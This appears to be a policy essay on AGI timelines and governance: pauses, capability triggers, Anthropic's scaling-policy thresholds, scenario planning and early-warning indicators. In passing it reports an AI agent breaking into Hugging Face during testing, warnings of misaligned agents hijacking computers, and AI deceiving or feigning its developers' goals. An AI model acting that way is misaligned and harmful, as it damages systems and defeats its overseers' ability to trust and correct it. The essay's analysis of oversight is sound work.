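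Others conclude that the United States can't risk stopping. If AGI is months away, a country that is a few months ahead might get it first. Amodei wants to slow down but rejects a pause, partly because he says authoritarian states must not build AI first. The main question is how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones so closely, by training on the output of their models and adopting methods they have already proved. A US slowdown would leave Chinese companies less to copy, so ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing would shrink the lead but probably not end it.

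Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, that advantage is increasingly like having a larger research staff. These arguments support a slowdown of months, but they don't show that the United States could safely stop alone for the "many years" Lifland thinks it will take to make the risk very small. For that reason, Lifland thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary.

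The remaining approach is to prepare for the damage. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, misaligned AI agents could create networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companies and governments can fix software and plan for outages in that time, and Fist and colleagues recommend faster development of technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption. These defenses are useful with or without a pause, but they are a poor substitute for one if the danger is an AI that people can't control, because defenders would have only months to prepare for a system nobody has seen.

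### What officials say about timing

Officials have heard short timelines directly. In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House's science office its prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, according to Redwood Research. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

Legislators arguing for AI laws in 2026 have mostly cited incidents and the speed of progress, and rarely forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the revised FRONTIER Act, argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028, the next presidential election year, to act. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for laws because, she argued, technology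 executives can't police themselves.

AI company leaders talk more about how slowly governments move compared with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In September he asked companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislators worked, because passing laws takes time.

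### The costs of planning for the wrong date

A government that wrongly assumes AGI is months away may pass a bad law in a hurry. The Hugging Face breach led to the AI Kill Switch Act, but Broadband Breakfast's account suggests that the bill might not cover that breach. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, while the breach began during a test of an unreleased model.

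The first version of the FRONTIER Act had a different flaw. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi pointed out that it would have permanently blocked states from enforcing their own rules, even if the federal official in charge had no interest in enforcement or the enforcement system didn't exist yet. Trahan's revision in November would let states keep stronger laws. A rushed vote in July could have made a serious mistake permanent, but four more months of work removed it.

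Emergency powers also concentrate control. An official with the power to halt a dangerous model can use that power to threaten a company for political reasons. Fist and colleagues reject any new regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

Planning for imminent AGI could hurt slow reforms most. Officials who expect AGI in 2027 have little reason to redesign schools or the tax system, since the changes would come too late. But if AGI arrives in 2040, a decade-long reform would be ready if it started in 2027 and not if it started in 2035. Governments could avoid this problem by starting slow reforms alongside urgent measures, but legislators have limited time and attention.

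A wrong date also damages credibility. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* reports that in November 2025, when Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry that people had promoted a 2027 scenario so heavily. Marcus argued that the country had built its policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. The scenario's caveats about the date did little to protect its credibility once the year had become the headline. Marcus then made the opposite mistake by stating flatly that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Anyone who relied on that statement had to reconsider within a year.

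If a government assumes AGI is decades away and is wrong, it will at best have emergency powers, but no experienced staff to decide when to use them. It could order a company to stop development but might not be able to tell whether the company had obeyed. It would also have to negotiate with China during the crisis, without a tested way to verify a deal.

Such a government would probably also pass hasty laws. Fist and colleagues worry that a political backlash against AI will produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centers. Voters have already approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. These restrictions may reduce local noise and electricity costs, but they don't let anyone test a dangerous model or shut it down.

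## Can policy be written so that it does not depend on a date?

A law can take effect when AI reaches a stated level of ability instead of on a stated day. Such a rule imposes little burden if AGI is decades away and, at least in principle, applies in time if AGI is months away. Governments can also choose measures that are useful on any timeline, or make society better at absorbing shocks. All three approaches take the date out of the policy's text, but preparations take time, so deciding when to start them usually still requires an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

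### Triggers

A trigger is a measurable event, fixed in advance, that puts a rule or action into effect. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea for AI in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are missing.

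Karnofsky's main example is AI that can guide someone through building a chemical or biological weapon. The trigger might be a model that gives a person with a college degree, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, more than a 10% chance of success. The developer could then release the model only if determined users couldn't get such advice from it, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. Someone who expects this ability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can both accept the commitment, because the skeptic expects it to require little more than testing. A few months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six abilities that might warrant similar commitments.

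Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but lets each developer choose its own.

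To decide which models they cover, these laws rely on a cruder trigger, the amount of computing used in training. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵. A company knows before training begins whether it will cross such a line. But training methods improve, by about 200% a year according to the review of Cotra's model, so the same computing goes three times as far each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ after

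log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years.

Unless lawmakers lower a fixed computing threshold, a company could within about two years build a model as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover while staying well under it. A law with a fixed threshold therefore stops working as intended after a time, even if it has no expiry date.

### From a measurement to an action

The company threshold most relevant to AGI timelines is the one for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress.

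1. **Measure.** Anthropic compares the current growth in its models' overall ability with the fastest growth it sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to the research.
2. **Threshold.** The ratio must reach 2, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the increase.
3. **Action.** Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such models. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and to test its models' behavior and its own safeguards more thoroughly.

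METR's estimate of this ratio, 1.9, is too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts that the company said in August it had not. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

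Crossing the line would not force Anthropic to stop. The policy recommends that every developer at this stage have security strong enough to withstand the best-resourced attackers, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Its firmer promises depend on its competitors. For example, it will delay a model as needed if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build one as capable.

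Now suppose the required action is a security upgrade that takes a year and must be ready when AI alone has doubled the pace of research. In one of the AI Futures Project's calculations, AI multiplied the pace by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. The extra speed therefore grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold in six months. At that rate it reaches 1.0 in January 2027. A year earlier it would have been

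1.0 / 3.5² ≈ 0.08.

So the company would have had to start the upgrade when AI was speeding up its research by only 8%. METR's range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3, so its method could not have detected such a small effect. This trigger could start a pause or an outside review in time, but a project that takes a year has to begin before anyone can tell that the trigger is near.

Karnofsky's remedy is to build in a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is close. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed some of its tests to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict buffers with its techniques.

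### How triggers fail

A trigger needs a test that still works near the threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models score too high for the test to tell them apart. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's report of that name, this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research.

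Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, it said that ruling out this capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and the July version contains only the higher threshold. In place of the lower one, the company now publishes regular risk reports whether or not a model crosses a threshold. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the first report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

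Companies can also cross a threshold long before outsiders find out, because they use new models internally first. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and Zvi points out that the acceleration is clear only when their scores are included. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks later, which is long enough for AI's time horizon to double if it doubles every 3.6 months.

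Competition pressures companies to loosen their thresholds. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability. It also promised to define each safety level before reaching the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under its third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that a later version of the policy had replaced that promise.

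The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, supported the change and now prefers ambitious goals to specific commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi welcomes the company's openness but thinks the company broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic's argument is a good reason to put triggers into law, where they would bind its competitors too. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low.

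Safeguards can fail even when a company keeps its threshold. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests.

Redactions make all of these failures harder to detect. Anthropic could veto or redact the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but removed nothing. It did redact METR's November assessment, and because the threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size, those redactions mean the public cannot check whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, ETV Bharat reported.

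Governments may also ignore a trigger once it is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a 2020 commitment to pause if AI showed deceptive behavior or pretended to share its developers' goals. AI has since done or nearly done both, and nobody has paused for that reason. This is one reason to specify the required action along with the threshold, before anyone knows which company it will burden.

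### Planning for several futures

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by researchers at RAND, is wary of automatic "trip wires" for similar reasons. It notes that AI has passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any single achievement changing policy dramatically. It would instead use triggers to make governments reassess their plans. For example, AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself would cast doubt on the longer timelines.

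The report separates policies that are worth having on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, forums for international coordination, and steady support for research and training, which are costly to stop and restart whenever forecasts change. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which suit a short timeline, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which suits a longer one.

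Robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed for problems on which people can't agree about the probabilities, offers a way to compare such policies:

1. List the available measures.
2. Estimate the net value of each measure in each plausible future.
3. For each future, calculate how far each measure falls short of the best one. This shortfall is its *regret*.
4. Prefer the measure whose worst regret is smallest.
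5. Find the futures in which that measure does badly, and try to improve it.

The values in this table are invented to show how the method works.

| Measure | AGI in months | AGI in years | AGI in decades | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in early 2027 | 40 | −10 | −30 | 50 |
| Regulator that opens in mid-2028 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 35 |
| Required reports on chip use and incidents | 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
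| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Required reports have the smallest worst regret, although they aren't the best measure in any of the three futures. A government can also combine measures. If their values can be added, reports and a regulator together are worth 25, 60 and 15 in those futures.

The government could then add a pause that begins only if a trigger is met. Suppose the trigger works 70% of the time when AGI is months away and never gives a false alarm. The conditional pause adds 28 in the first future and nothing in the others, bringing the totals to 53, 60 and 15. An unconditional pause would do harm in two of the three futures.

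This comparison doesn't require agreement on a date, but it does depend on the values assigned. If a pause were worth more than 70 rather than 40 when AGI is months away, it would have the smallest worst regret of the four single measures.

Real scenario exercises cover more than three futures. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 factors that could shape advanced AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, none of which is about the year AGI will arrive. One is whether AI can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

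The weak point of this approach is that it discards some scenarios. For example, the team ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, so anyone who relies on the team's scenarios has no plan for that case. The project also took eight months, from August 2024 to April 2025, which is a long time in this field.

The RAND report identifies five gaps that make such planning harder:

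- Few independent teams check the most influential forecasting models.
- Forecasters answer too few questions that events will settle within two years.
- Tests of AI wear out faster than researchers replace them.
- No validated model connects what AI can do with how the economy will change.
- Nobody has real-time indicators of a rapid rise in ability.

Its authors concede that on the shortest timelines, most of the research they propose would come too late to matter.

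### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, so that it can limit and repair damage that nobody predicted. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they favor measures such as stronger cyber defenses, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a single holder's mistake could then affect everyone.

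The case for resilience doesn't depend on who is right about how fast AI will advance. Many resilience measures could be worth their cost even if AGI never arrives, because criminals already attack computer systems and pandemics can begin without AI.

The main objection to resilience is that it may not be enough if AI improves suddenly. Hospitals and power companies need months or years to replace vulnerable systems, and they can't prepare for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. Nobody could repair some kinds of damage, such as a permanent loss of control over AI.

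Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI's abilities in a laboratory don't give it power in the world until people connect it to important systems and give it authority, which takes time, and that defenders can use the same AI as attackers. This answer is good for AI that spreads through the economy in the usual way, but weaker for AI that improves itself inside a company, which doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. Narayanan's position also assumes there will be a clear warning, so a government that relies on resilience needs good early indicators almost as much as one that relies on triggers.

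### Which indicators would give the earliest warning?

The most useful indicators concern AI research itself, because faster research could bring every other dangerous ability forward.

| Indicator | Recent reading | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | AI companies |
| Speed of progress compared with the past | About 1.9 times at Anthropic by October 2026 | AI companies and any auditors they admit |
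| Time horizon | About a work week in November 2026 | METR and other outside testers |

The share of research that AI leads should change first, since a company has to hand work over to AI before doing so can affect the pace of its research. A change in pace shows up only after several new models have been tested. Time horizons are the easiest for outsiders to measure, but those measurements usually cover models that companies have already released.

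Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic measures the share on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). AI "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

Whether AI has crossed a policy threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. The RAND report suggests that governments rethink their plans if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. In August, Anthropic was at 26% if only work that AI leads counts, but above 90% if work on which AI collaborates counts too. The odds that AI led a given piece of work had risen about 35-fold in six months, and at that rate the AI-led share would have passed 50% by late October. Two readings are too few to establish a trend, but a rise this fast shows that annual reports would be too slow.

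The companies have most of the data, but each has little reason to publish its share unless the others do, since it could help competitors or attract regulators. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that no standard method exists and that companies may end up using AI to evaluate AI's work. A law could overcome the companies' reluctance by requiring all leading developers to report at once, and it could specify a standard method for them to use.

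Current reporting duties are a start. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, by default every three months. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, and for an analysis within 30 days if the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. At the recent pace of progress, time horizons could almost double between quarterly reports.

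Laws that rely on frameworks written by the companies also have a loophole. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who complains that the separate framework Anthropic uses for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal use. Lawmakers could close the loophole by listing the indicators in the law itself. Companies could give a regulator the full figures in confidence every month and publish a summary, while outside testers measured the time horizons of unreleased models. That would protect trade secrets without leaving the company as the only judge of whether it has crossed its own threshold.
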